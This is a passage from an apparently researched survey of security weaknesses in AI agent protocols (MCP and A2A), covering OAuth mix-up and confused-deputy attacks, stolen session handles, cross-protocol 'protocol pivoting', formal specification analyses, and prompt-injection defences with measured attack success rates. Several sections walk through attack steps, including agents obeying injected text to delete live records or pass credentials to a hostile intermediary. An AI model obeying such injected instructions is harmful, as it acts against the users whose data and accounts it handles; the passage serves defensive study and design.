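Version 2025-06-18 requires clients to name the server they want a token for, in a field called `resource`. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), this is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. If an impostor imitates a travel server at a misspelled address, the client fills in the field from the address it is connecting to, so the impostor can't substitute the real server's address. The authorisation server can show the user the misspelled address, and it issues a token valid only there. If the impostor tries the token at the real travel server, that server must reject it.

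This works only if the authorisation server supports the field. A server that doesn't will ignore the field and issue an ordinary token, which is why den.dev calls the measure "best-effort". The July 2026 rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), keep the same condition. Kale lists tokens tied to one server among the changes in the July 2026 version, but that requirement was already a year old.

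The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that service. If it passed on the client's token, its clients or a thief with a stolen token could reach the other service, and that service's logs would show the wrong caller.

### A proxy that acts for the wrong client

Many MCP servers are proxies for a service that someone else runs. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 connected users to outside services this way. Such a proxy can become a confused deputy even when no language model is involved.

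Suppose Maya uses a proxy that connects AI applications to her cloud drive. The proxy uses the same client ID with the drive company for every application. Maya logs in through an application she trusts and approves the proxy's access, which the drive's authorisation server records in a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers their own application with the proxy, using a redirect address they control, and sends Maya a link that starts a login. When she clicks it, the drive's authorisation server finds the cookie and skips the approval page. The proxy then sends its own login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use Maya's drive through the proxy.

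MCP's official security guidance requires such a proxy to record which applications each user has approved. Before sending the user to the outside service, the proxy must show its own approval page with the application's name, the permissions and the redirect address. This remedy is much more dependable than any available defense against prompt injection, because the proxy is ordinary software and can identify which application started each login.

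### November 2025: a name for the client

The attack on Maya also depends on how easily a stranger can register an application. An AI application may connect to servers its developer doesn't know about, so the developer can't register it with each one beforehand. The March 2025 version recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client registers itself and receives an ID at once. Some authorisation servers let anyone register any redirect address. On those servers, an attacker can register their own address, send a victim the login link, and collect the authorisation code when the victim approves.

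Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested, and registration flaws in 96.6% of them. They chose these servers from 2,428 that used OAuth, taking only those that offered automatic registration and that they could test from start to finish, so the percentages don't describe OAuth servers in general. They did not take real users' data, so they confirmed the missing checks without completing the attacks.

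Version 2025-11-25 recommended a different method, Client ID Metadata Documents, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under this method, an application's ID is the address of a document on its developer's website, which lists the application's name and permitted redirect addresses. An attacker can't add a redirect address without controlling the website.

Desktop applications remain a problem, because they usually receive the code at a local address on the user's computer. A hostile program on that computer can cite the real application's document and listen at a local address, so the user sees the real application's name on the approval page but the hostile program receives the code. Authorisation servers must display the redirect address and should add a warning if it is local, but a legitimate desktop application would trigger the same warning. The new method also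 makes the authorisation server fetch an address that a stranger supplied. An attacker could use this to reach pages on the server's internal network unless the operator blocks such addresses.

Two smaller changes in the same version limit damage. A server can ask for more permissions when a task requires them, so a client can start with a token that is less useful to a thief. Servers must also refuse web requests from an invalid origin, which closes the route a hostile website could have used to reach a local program such as MCP Inspector.

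### July 2026: the mix-up attack

None of these measures stops an attacker who runs an authorisation server. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, points out that a traditional web application often relies on a single authorisation server, while an MCP client may deal with many. A hostile server can trick the client into sending it an authorisation code that an honest server issued.

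Lauber's *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* explains the attack with an AI application called SmartHome, an MCP server called PetsMCP, and two authorisation servers, the honest Guinea Pig and the hostile Cat.

1. The user asks SmartHome to feed the pets. PetsMCP offers a choice of authorisation servers, one of which is Cat under the name "Gu1nea P1g". The user picks it by mistake.
2. SmartHome opens Cat's login address. Cat immediately redirects the browser to Guinea Pig, with a request that appears to come from SmartHome.
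3. The user sees Guinea Pig's genuine approval page and approves.
4. Guinea Pig sends a code to SmartHome's redirect address.
5. SmartHome started this login with Cat, so it sends the code to Cat, along with the PKCE secret.
6. Cat exchanges the code for a token at Guinea Pig and passes the token back to SmartHome.

The pets get fed and nobody notices anything wrong, but Cat now has a working token for PetsMCP. PKCE doesn't prevent this because SmartHome gives Cat the secret. Tying the token to one server doesn't prevent it either, because the token is meant for PetsMCP.

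The July 2026 version addresses this with a field called `iss`, for issuer, in which the authorisation server identifies itself when it returns a code. The client must record the issuer it expects before it opens the login page, and check that `iss` matches before it sends the code anywhere. SmartHome would have recorded Cat, so it would stop when the response named Guinea Pig. The OAuth community had known about mix-up attacks since 2016. The other standard remedy is a separate redirect address for each authorisation server. Lauber (2026) rejected it in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* because a client's published document can't list an address for every authorisation server the client might meet.

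Clients must check the field if it is present, but authorisation servers are only advised to send it. If it is missing, the client rejects the code only if the authorisation server had advertised that it would send the field. In a mix-up, the client looks for that advertisement on the attacker's server, and Cat has no reason to advertise the field. SmartHome is therefore protected only if Guinea Pig sends it. The maintainers expect to make the field compulsory in a later version.

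The changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), adds that a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. DeCock compares this to not reusing passwords. The changelog also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, although clients can still use it where the newer method isn't available. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) notes that the authorisation changes apply long-established OAuth practice and introduce no new concepts.

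### The end of sessions

Up to November 2025, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and list the features each supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory, but server developers could choose whether to use session IDs.

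An attacker who obtained a session ID could sometimes take over the session. *MCP-38* describes attackers capturing an ID from network traffic or working out the pattern a server uses to generate them. The official Python SDK made takeover easier because, according to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), it matched requests to sessions by ID alone, without checking that the logged-in user had started the session.

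The July 2026 version removed the handshake and the session ID, mainly for practical reasons. A company running many copies of a server had to send each client back to the copy that held its session, or share session records among the copies. Developers also couldn't predict how long a session would last, because ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user closed the program.

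Each request now carries its own protocol version and list of client features, so any copy of the server can answer it. A request can also include the client's name, but *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that this is only a description. A server that granted access based on the name would be trusting whatever the caller wrote, so proof of identity has to come from the access token.

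A server that needs to remember something between calls can create a handle. In Alexander's example, a shopping server offers a tool called `create_basket`, which returns an ID such as "bsk_a1b2c3". The model reads the ID and includes it when it calls the tools that add an item or check out. Several agents can share one basket while each uses its own browser, which would not be possible with a single session.

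Servers can no longer change their tool lists as a side effect of an earlier call, but they can still change them over time, so a rug pull remains possible.

### Can an attacker steal or plant a handle?

The old session ID travelled in a part of the request that the model normally didn't see, whereas a handle is part of the conversation. Kale argues that anyone who can read or insert text there can exploit the handle, so an attacker could get a valid one through a prompt injection in a support ticket, without attacking the server itself.

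Alexander replies that a handle should work like the ID of a Google document. The ID appears in web addresses and browser histories, but a person who copies it still needs permission to open the document. The official guidance follows this approach. A server with authorisation must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity. It should store each handle with the ID of the user who created it, taken from the verified token, and refuse anyone else. If an attacker steals the ID of Maya's basket and presents it with their own token, the server rejects the request. The same check blocks a simple planted handle. If hostile text persuades Maya's agent to use the attacker's basket, the server refuses because Maya's token doesn't match the basket's owner.

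The check can't help when injected text makes the agent use the wrong one of the user's own handles. An agent might have one connection to a test database and another to the live one, and an injection could make it delete records through the live connection. Both handles belong to the user, so the server would accept either. This is the confused deputy problem, and several handles in one conversation give the attacker more to choose from than a single session did. Alexander counts it as an advantage that a user can pass a handle to a colleague, but this complicates the check because the server then has to accept some handles from people who did not create them.

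On a server without authentication, a handle has no owner to check, so anyone who has it can use it. Alexander recommends long random handles that expire. These are hard to guess, but an injection can still copy one from the conversation. Kale describes a stolen handle as a valid credential, which is accurate for servers without authentication and for any whose developers omit the ownership check, but wrong for a server that follows the guidance. The protocol can't enforce the check because it treats a handle as ordinary text.

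### Requests from server to client

Servers sometimes need to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files. Earlier versions of MCP recommended that servers do this only while handling a client request. The July 2026 version made this a requirement, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can no longer interrupt the user with an unrelated question, but a hostile one can still ask a misleading question whenever the agent calls one of its tools.

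The server now returns its question as the result of the call, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The server can also attach a note about the unfinished work, which the client is supposed to send back unchanged. A hostile client could alter the note, for example by replacing the names of the files to delete. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* explains that servers must protect the note against tampering if it affects permissions or the outcome of the task. Tying the note to one user and one original request is only a recommendation.

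Servers could also use a feature called Sampling to request text from the client's model. The November 2025 version let these requests include tools. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that Sampling complicated trust because a server that was supposed to answer the client could call back into the client's model. The July 2026 version deprecated Sampling and advises server developers to use a model provider directly. The feature still works, and the maintainers can't remove it before 28 July 2027, so deprecation alone doesn't protect anyone whose client leaves it on.

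### MCP Apps and long-running tasks

MCP Apps, an official extension, lets a server supply an interactive page, such as a form or a chart, that the host displays inside the conversation. Kale warns that this brings an old web attack, stored cross-site scripting, into AI applications. An attacker uses a tool to save a script in the server's data, for example as part of a customer's name, and the script runs when another user opens the page.

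The host displays the page in a sandbox, which isolates it from the host's own page and cookies. Servers declare their page templates in advance so the host can review them, and any action the page requests goes through the same approval process as a direct tool call. Kale accepts that the sandbox limits a full takeover. But a review of the template won't find a script that arrives later in the data, so the server's developer still has to make the page display saved text without running it. A script that does run could change what the user sees in the page and request tool calls under a misleading label.

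The Tasks extension handles work that takes too long for a single call. The server returns a task ID, and the client uses it to check progress, supply further input or cancel. A different client can take over the task with the same ID, which Jaiswal describes as a strength, but an outsider who has the ID might do so too. If a software deployment is waiting for a person's approval, the outsider could approve it and read the result.

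Task IDs need the same ownership check as baskets. Kale says servers must tie each task to an identity because there is no longer a session to tie it to. The maintainers removed the command that listed tasks because they saw no safe way to limit the list to one client's tasks without sessions. This makes attacks harder because an attacker now has to get an ID some other way, but a server that accepts any valid ID is still unsafe once one leaks.

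### Adoption since July

All four main developer kits supported the new version on the day of its release, while Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The official Ruby kit has since gained full support (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Kale concludes from the early support that the new attack surface is already live. That is likely for some servers, but support in the kits doesn't show how many servers use the new version, or how many of those check who owns a handle.

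Alexander's survey gives some idea of how much work migration involves. A language model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, and 90% did not use the session ID in their own code. Only 2.5% stored application data by session, and 0.5% used the session ID as part of login. Because the survey took place before the release, it measures only how many servers would have to change. Counting those that have changed will require new methods, because Zhou and colleagues identified live servers by sending the old handshake, and the same scan could miss a server that supports only the July version.

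Kale's warnings about handles, apps and tasks are based on the new version's design and don't measure how often attackers exploit it. The hostile server that a planted AGENTS.md file added to Codex in October 2026 did not depend on any of these features. Older weaknesses also remain, because the maintainers removed sessions without a transition period and servers that rely on sessions can stay on an earlier version. A client that supports both versions will use the older one, including its session ID, with such a server.

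## 2026: weaknesses in the specifications, alone and in combination

Most changes to MCP's login rules responded to attacks already described. In 2026, several research groups started from the specifications instead. They set out what a protocol requires and permits, then looked for harm an attacker could do while following every rule.

The method, which comes from work on older network protocols, treats a protocol as a set of states and permitted moves between them. An A2A task, for example, can go from submitted to working, pause for input, return to working and end as completed. Researchers can list the states and moves, then check whether any route through them leads to harm, such as one customer reading another's data. Researchers also used formal analysis to discover the mix-up attack on OAuth.

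Any program that does only what the specification requires has this kind of weakness. Developers can do more than it requires, so the method shows what the specification allows but not how many deployed agents are vulnerable.

### Three gaps in MCP

Maloyan and Namiot examined MCP's first version by reading it closely, without building a formal model. They identified three gaps:

- **Self-declared capabilities.** A server declares what it offers, such as tools or data, and the client has no outside authority to check this against. According to the paper, clients also did not have to hold a server to its declaration, so a server could later use a feature it had not declared.
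- **Sampling.** When a server requested text from the client's model, it could mark its own words as the user's, and the host did not have to show the difference.
- **Trust between servers.** MCP defined no boundary between servers, so one server's output could influence calls to another.

The researchers then assembled 847 attack scenarios, 710 of them adapted from InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared agents that used MCP with agents that called the same tools directly, and later repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

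| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Influence from one server on another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The abstract gives the increase due to MCP as 23–41%, but the increases in the results range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. More importantly, the paper doesn't explain what caused them. Both setups used the same tools, hostile text and prompting. An agent that calls tools directly also collects their results in one context window, with no boundary between tools. If the models read the same text in both setups, the protocol should have made little difference. The text probably reached them differently in some way, and until someone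 identifies how, the comparison is weak evidence that MCP itself doubles the risk. The result for Sampling is easier to interpret because direct calls have no such feature.

### AttestMCP

Under AttestMCP, an authority run by a company such as Anthropic or Cursor would issue each server a certificate listing the capabilities it may use. Every message would carry a cryptographic code tying it to that server, plus a timestamp and a one-time number to prevent an attacker from resending old messages. The host would label Sampling requests with the server's name and ask the user before data passed from one server to another.

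These changes cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. They added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the client had to check a certificate for the first time, and 2.4 milliseconds when it had a saved result. Both delays are small compared with the half a second to two seconds a model typically takes to respond.

AttestMCP may improve security less in normal use than reported. By default, it asks the user to approve transfers between servers, and in a separate test of isolation, this setting let 31.7% of attacks across servers succeed. The 8.7% reported for AttestMCP matches that test's result for blocking all such transfers. The paper does not explain the difference. It also assumes that users read each request carefully, but acknowledges that real users may get into the habit of clicking "Allow".

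It is also unclear how much the certificates contribute. A certified mail server can deliver a hostile email, and the message will carry a valid code. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to this kind of injection, which they believe cannot be solved at the protocol level. They did not test the parts of AttestMCP separately or try attacks designed to bypass it. They also tested a much simpler measure, telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

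Of the three gaps, the July 2026 version of MCP mainly affects Sampling. It deprecates the feature and limits when a server can contact the client. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet company Akamai, therefore counts unsolicited server prompts among the risks that the new version eliminates, although clients can still leave Sampling on. The other two gaps remain, because the new login rules cover neither a server's claims about its tools nor its influence on calls to other servers.

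The July version may have introduced new security gaps. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a warning from Akamai that a request's HTTP headers can conflict with its body. A security gateway that reads only the headers could then approve one action while the server carries out another.

### A2ABreak: from 929 statements to 11 findings

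Lotfi and colleagues built a formal model of A2A version 1.0. Their software, A2ABreak, uses Claude models for most of the work, and people check the output between stages.

A2ABreak first splits the specification into short formal statements. One pass collects definitions, such as the fields in a message, and another collects rules about behaviour. After merging the two lists and checking each entry against the original text, the researchers had 929 statements. Only 283 described a state or a transition from one state to another. The software used these to build a finite-state machine, a complete list of states and permitted transitions, for each of six stages from discovery to the end of a task. The first versions contained 38 states and 245 transitions, many of them duplicates. The merged model has 37 states and 76 transitions.

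A language model then searches this model for suspicious features, such as a sensitive transition with no permission check. To count as a vulnerability, a candidate must have three parts, written (*π*, *ρ*, *φ*):

- *π* is a feasible trace, a sequence of transitions that parties can complete while obeying the specification.
- *ρ* is a security property that the trace violates. It has to be a goal that the specification itself states.
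- *φ* is a missing primitive, the rule or mechanism whose absence makes the trace possible.

Requiring full compliance, including with optional safeguards, rules out many plausible attack ideas. Given the specification without the state machine, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs. All failed, mainly because existing rules already prohibited them. A2ABreak found 11 vulnerabilities that passed, though the comparison isn't quite even because it had five runs of its search. One complete run cost about $41.

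The paper works through three of the 11 and lists the others by name. In plain terms, they are:

| Stage | Gap in the rules | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No proof that an agent has the skills it advertises | Confidential tasks go to an impostor |
| Discovery | No adequate rule for which signing keys to trust | A false Agent Card passes as genuine |
| Starting a task | Conversations have no owner | One client reads or alters another's conversation |
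| Doing the task | A stream of updates can continue after access ends | A former client still receives data |
| Doing the task | No integrity check on results sent in pieces | The client accepts an altered result |
| Doing the task | Simultaneous requests can affect the same task | The task changes between a permission check and the action |
| Doing the task | No check on the address that receives notifications | Updates go to the wrong place, or flood a victim |
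| Pausing | A request for a new login can widen access | An agent gains more rights than it should have |
| Pausing | The user's identity is lost when agents delegate | An agent in the middle collects credentials |
| Pausing | Agents can delegate in a circle | Each waits for another indefinitely |
| Pausing | No time limit on a paused task | Unfinished tasks use up capacity |

The last two closely resemble cycle overflow and half-open task flooding, which Li and colleagues carried out against A2A's sample software. Lotfi and colleagues did not attack running agents but list doing so as future work.

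### What 73.3% precision and 84.6% F1 imply

The five runs produced 17 different candidates, and A2ABreak's automatic check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 and found 11 real vulnerabilities, one duplicate and four false alarms, which were attacks that A2A's rules already prevent. Without expert review, a user of the software would have reported those four as real. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of the 15 findings were real, a precision of 73.3%.

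The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of all real vulnerabilities that the method finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so *R* = F1 × *P* / (2*P* − F1)

With these figures, *R* comes to 100%. The paper doesn't state this number, but its F1 score is possible only if it counts no missed vulnerabilities.

Nobody had an independent list of A2A's weaknesses, so the researchers could not count any that A2ABreak never proposed. The 100% means only that the automatic check discarded no candidate that the reviewers would have accepted. A2A may have more than 11 specification-level weaknesses.

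A2ABreak's results on 14 older protocols, for which other researchers had already prepared correct state machines, give a better indication of what the method might miss. It recovered 104 of their 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model judged whether differently worded labels meant the same thing. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, its state machine for A2A could lack some that attacks depend on.

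### Entering another client's conversation

A2A lets an agent group related tasks under a context ID, so that it can remember a client's preferences and earlier approvals. Suppose a law firm's assistant has spent a week arranging a trip with a travel company's agent, and a rival firm also uses that agent, with its own valid login.

The rival's client sends the travel agent a message that includes the law firm's context ID but no task ID. The agent checks that the context and task belong together, but the message names no task, so the check finds no mismatch. The agent then creates a new task in the law firm's conversation. Its answer draws on the conversation's history and might reveal whom the firm is visiting. The rival's message also stays in that history, where it can influence the law firm's next booking, as a poisoned memory would.

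A2A requires agents to check that a client has the right to act on a task, because each task belongs to the client that created it. The attack complies with the specification because A2A has no such requirement for contexts and explicitly allows a client to start a new task by supplying only a context ID.

The attacker must know the ID, and Lotfi and colleagues assume they do. If an agent uses long random IDs, the attacker would need to find one in a leaked log or trick another agent into revealing it. Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A bind each context to its creator and require agents to reject anyone else unless the creator has shared it. MCP's July 2026 guidance has much the same rule for handles. Developers can already add this check to an A2A agent, but an agent without it still complies with the standard.

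### Losing the user's identity along a chain

The other attack that Lotfi and colleagues consider most severe is harder for one developer to prevent. A2A messages do not carry the user's identity. Each agent identifies only the agent that contacted it directly. The attack works as follows, using the example of a user called Maya:

1. Maya asks her assistant to plan a trip. The assistant delegates the job to a planning agent, logging in with its own credentials.
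2. An attacker controls the planning agent, which delegates part of the work to a booking agent.
3. The booking agent needs access to Maya's airline account, so it pauses the task and asks for authorisation.
4. The request passes back through the planning agent to the assistant. It doesn't identify the booking agent or show how many agents have handled it.
5. Maya sees what looks like a request from her own assistant and obtains the credential from the airline, which doesn't know about the chain either.
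6. The credential travels back down the chain. The planning agent keeps a copy and can use it again later.

Maya could not tell whether the booking agent needed the credential or the planning agent had invented the request. The specification requires credentials to be protected, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that this requirement can't be enforced here because the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive them. The finding is slightly less clear-cut under their own test, because a planning agent that reuses Maya's credential arguably violates the requirement, even though no other party could detect it.

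Their remedy has two parts. A signed token would travel with the task and record the original user and every agent in the chain, so Maya and the airline could see who was asking. The credential would also work only for the booking agent, so the planning agent's copy would be useless. The remedy requires a change to the standard, because the record is complete only if every agent passes it on.

The researchers tested these two fixes, and a third for unproven skills, in separate mathematical models. With only A2A's existing protections in place, a program found a sequence of steps in each model that violated the security goal. Once they added the missing mechanism, the program found none. This supports the logic of the fixes, but whether they work with existing software remains untested.

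Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity attacks to A2A's maintainers along with the proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee has responded, and the researchers are working with it on changes to the specification. Their paper does not describe any completed changes or give the committee's view of the other nine findings.

### AgentRFC: one list of requirements for five protocols

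A2ABreak evaluates A2A against the protocol's own stated goals. Zheng and Zhang instead wrote one set of requirements, AgentRFC, and applied it to MCP, A2A, ANP and the two protocols abbreviated ACP. They divide an agent protocol into six layers: secure transport, message format, sessions, identity and trust, consent and the meaning of messages, and audit records. Secure transport was the only layer they considered complete in every protocol. Each protocol had gaps in at least four of the six layers.

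They also define 11 principles. Eight concern security, such as verifiable identity, explicit consent and safe behaviour after an error. The other three require well-defined messages, complete rules for sessions, and security that still holds when protocols are combined. They wrote each principle in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. A program explored every state that a small version of each protocol, usually with two or three agents, could reach, and recorded the steps that led to any violation. A violation in the small version is real to the extent that the model is accurate, but finding none would not prove a larger system safe.

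The principle on delegation applies to any two different agents *A* and *B*:

delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ original_caps[*A*]

*A* may give *B* only permissions that *A* originally had. If Maya's assistant can only read her calendar, it cannot give a travel agent permission to spend her money. A2A has no rule about this.

Zheng and Zhang say the aim is to stop permissions from growing as agents pass them on, but their formula doesn't quite match that aim. If the assistant properly lets the travel agent read the calendar, and the travel agent passes that permission on to a hotel's agent, the formula counts a violation because the travel agent did not originally have the permission. A protocol could also follow the principle and still allow confused deputy attacks like the one on ServiceNow, in which a weak agent asked a powerful one to copy confidential text. The formula would not count that attack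 as a violation because the powerful agent used its own rights and no permission changed hands.

### What counts as one of the 33 violations

The analysis found 33 violations across the five protocols. Some are failures to follow a protocol's own rules, and others are requirements that Zheng and Zhang added. They label each one by its origin:

| Origin of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The protocol makes it binding | MCP servers must sanitise tool output |
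| The protocol recommends it | MCP servers should make tokens expire |
| Zheng and Zhang add it for security | A2A agents should delegate only permissions they have |
| Zheng and Zhang add it for completeness | ANP should define its sessions in full |

These labels affect how a violation can be fixed. The maintainers of a software kit can treat a broken binding rule as a bug, while a requirement missing from A2A would have to be proposed as a new feature. The paper gives examples of each kind but not the number of violations in each, so readers can't tell how many of the 33 break a protocol's own rules.

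The number of checks is also uncertain. Five protocols and 11 principles would give 55, but the researchers report elsewhere that one protocol failed four of the seven principles checked. ANP's white paper is often too vague to show whether a principle holds, and the researchers class many of the protocol's results as ambiguous.

To see whether the violations occur in real software, Zheng and Zhang turned the recorded steps into 42 tests and ran them on reference kits for two protocols and on official sample servers. The tests sent hostile text through tools, called tools that a server had not declared, and checked whether credentials still worked after a session closed. The paper's introduction describes the tests as confirming the violations, but a later section calls the testing ongoing and withholds detailed findings until the affected developers have had time to respond.

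Some of those results may also be out of date. One principle requires credentials to be revoked when a session closes, and the paper faults MCP for not requiring this. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol sessions, so the researchers would need to restate the principle before applying it, for example in terms of when a token expires.

### Two protocols joined by a bridge

Companies often need both MCP and A2A, and may connect them through a bridge, a program that passes information between them. Suppose a company's agent reads a support ticket through an MCP server, and the bridge turns the content into an A2A task for a billing agent. If a stranger has hidden an instruction in the ticket, the instruction reaches the billing agent as a request from the company's own system. MCP has no rules about what the billing agent may do, and A2A has none about where the text came from.

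Zheng and Zhang call the missing property composition safety, meaning that security properties which hold for separate protocols still hold when someone combines them. They built five models of combined systems:

- MCP with A2A, where hostile tool output leads to wider delegation, as in the billing example.
- One MCP server calling another, where the client trusts the hidden server without knowing that it is there.
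- MCP with a protocol that has different consent rules, where an agent can avoid asking the user by taking the route with weaker rules.
- A2A with another protocol, where the two disagree about who has authority and when credentials end.
- Separate A2A systems that delegate to each other without checking each other's permissions.

The models contained 21 safety conditions, and the program found violations of 20. The only one that held, because of how the researchers had built the model, required two federated A2A systems to stay isolated. Every condition for chained MCP servers failed, and the paper describes these as the most widely deployed of the arrangements.

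The result of 20 out of 21 is less surprising than it sounds, because no protocol has rules for bridges and the modelled bridges therefore have no protections that a protocol would require. Many of the conditions also refer directly to the bridge, such as the condition that its actions appear in at least one protocol's audit records, so an analysis of MCP or A2A alone could not have tested them. The models show that current standards leave bridge security entirely to the developer, but not how many developers have neglected it.

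Zheng and Zhang also claim violations across all protocol pairs. Five protocols make ten pairs, but the five models cover only three of them, because two models combine a protocol with itself. Their evidence doesn't cover a bridge between MCP and ANP, for instance.

Another formal study, *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), examines the same kind of connection, where software translates between MCP, A2A and FIPA-ACL, an older language for messages between agents. The inclusion of FIPA-ACL gives some support to the idea that the problem comes from translation in general rather than from something specific to MCP and A2A.

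### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026 news reports drew wider attention to a similar idea called "protocol pivoting". The term had already appeared in a May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), which defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains capabilities available only through another. The preprint describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker moves from MCP to A2A because agents trust delegated tasks. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates another over A2A to gain access to MCP tools. The third is a chain of prompt injections across protocols.

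The press calls the researcher behind the term Syed Anas Mohiuddin, while his own technical document lists him as Anas Mohiuddin Syed. That document, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), describes a four-step pivot. First, a hostile instruction enters text that an agent reads through MCP. The agent then calls an MCP tool that contacts an internal service. Next, it delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts it. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

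The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that Syed submitted as an individual in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It was due to expire on 3 December 2026. It proposes useful safeguards but wrongly claims that MCP has no binding security requirements. MCP has binding rules on tokens and tool output.

#### The flaws that organisations fixed

The October reports were newsworthy because they listed well-known organisations with vulnerable software. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city. The Russian technology site iXBT leaves out the city and adds the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government.

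According to Stanciuc, the shared flaw was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address they can't reach directly. On a cloud computer, a request to one such internal address can return the machine's credentials. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects to internal addresses without properly checking them, and iXBT gives the flaw a severity of 8 out of 10. Google added lists of permitted address ranges and blocked unsafe addresses. Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

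These are implementation flaws with a well-established remedy. Syed's draft recommends that a server check the actual network address when it connects, because an attacker can change where a domain name points after an earlier check. The server should repeat the check for every redirect. Google's flaw involved a single MCP server, and fixing it did not require changing MCP or A2A.

The cases therefore support a narrower claim than the name suggests. Several organisations made the same mistake in their MCP servers, which could serve as the second step of a pivot, but no case shows an attacker moving from MCP into A2A and gaining new powers there. The evidence in Syed's June draft is similarly limited. It reports tests of his scanning tool only on servers built for the purpose and explicitly leaves validation on production systems for later.

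#### Is it just prompt injection?

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, iXBT reports. Syed's own four steps support this view, since they begin with an injected instruction and continue only if a model obeys it. The scenario with an impersonated agent fits less well because the attacker starts with a false identity, but the attacker probably still has to send text that persuades another agent to act.

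If Vervier is right about the cause, a model that never obeyed injected text would stop most pivots at the first step. No such model exists, so it still matters where the instruction goes next. An ordinary injection into one agent can do only what that agent's tools allow. If that agent delegates over A2A, the next agent may have more powerful tools and no information about where the request came from. Lotfi and colleagues found the same loss of identity between A2A agents without assuming any prompt injection.

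The term "protocol pivoting" is most useful for deciding where to put a check. A bridge could record that a task came from a stranger's text and refuse to turn it into a payment request, regardless of which model read the text. But an MCP server that fetches internal addresses needs an address check, and calling that flaw protocol pivoting could lead the server's developer to look in the wrong place.

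## 2024 to 2026: defences, from training the model to limiting its powers

Developers have been training models to ignore injected instructions since 2024. Because no model does so reliably, other researchers have designed agents that stay safe even when an attacker fools the model.

### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares LLM applications to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposes ranking instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in text that tools return. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

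The researchers taught GPT-3.5 this order with invented examples. If a user asked a shopping assistant to answer in Spanish, the request fitted the developer's instructions and the training rewarded obeying it. If a web page told the assistant to forward the user's emails, the training rewarded the answer the model would have given without that instruction. The trained model was harder to hijack, even with kinds of attack the researchers had left out of training, but it also refused some harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

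This training can help an attacker if untrusted text arrives under the wrong label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to give privileged text more influence will do the same for an attacker's text if the software marks it as privileged. MCP makes this mislabelling easy. Claude's desktop app, for example, puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, which is meant for the developer's instructions, and a server using Sampling could mark its own text as the user's.

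Ranking also does little against hostile text that contains no instruction. A false error message or a flattering tool description may lead the model to choose a harmful action as the best way to do what the user asked.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that scans text for injections before the agent acts on it. Developers can add one without retraining the agent's model. When Debenedetti and colleagues added a detector to GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to about 8%. But the detector also flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed only about 41% of its ordinary tasks, down from 69%.

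Later detectors improved. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an attacker that adapted its text and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13.8% of attempts succeeded with no added safeguards, 10.8% with Anthropic's older safeguards, which included detectors, and 1.9% with its newer ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%.

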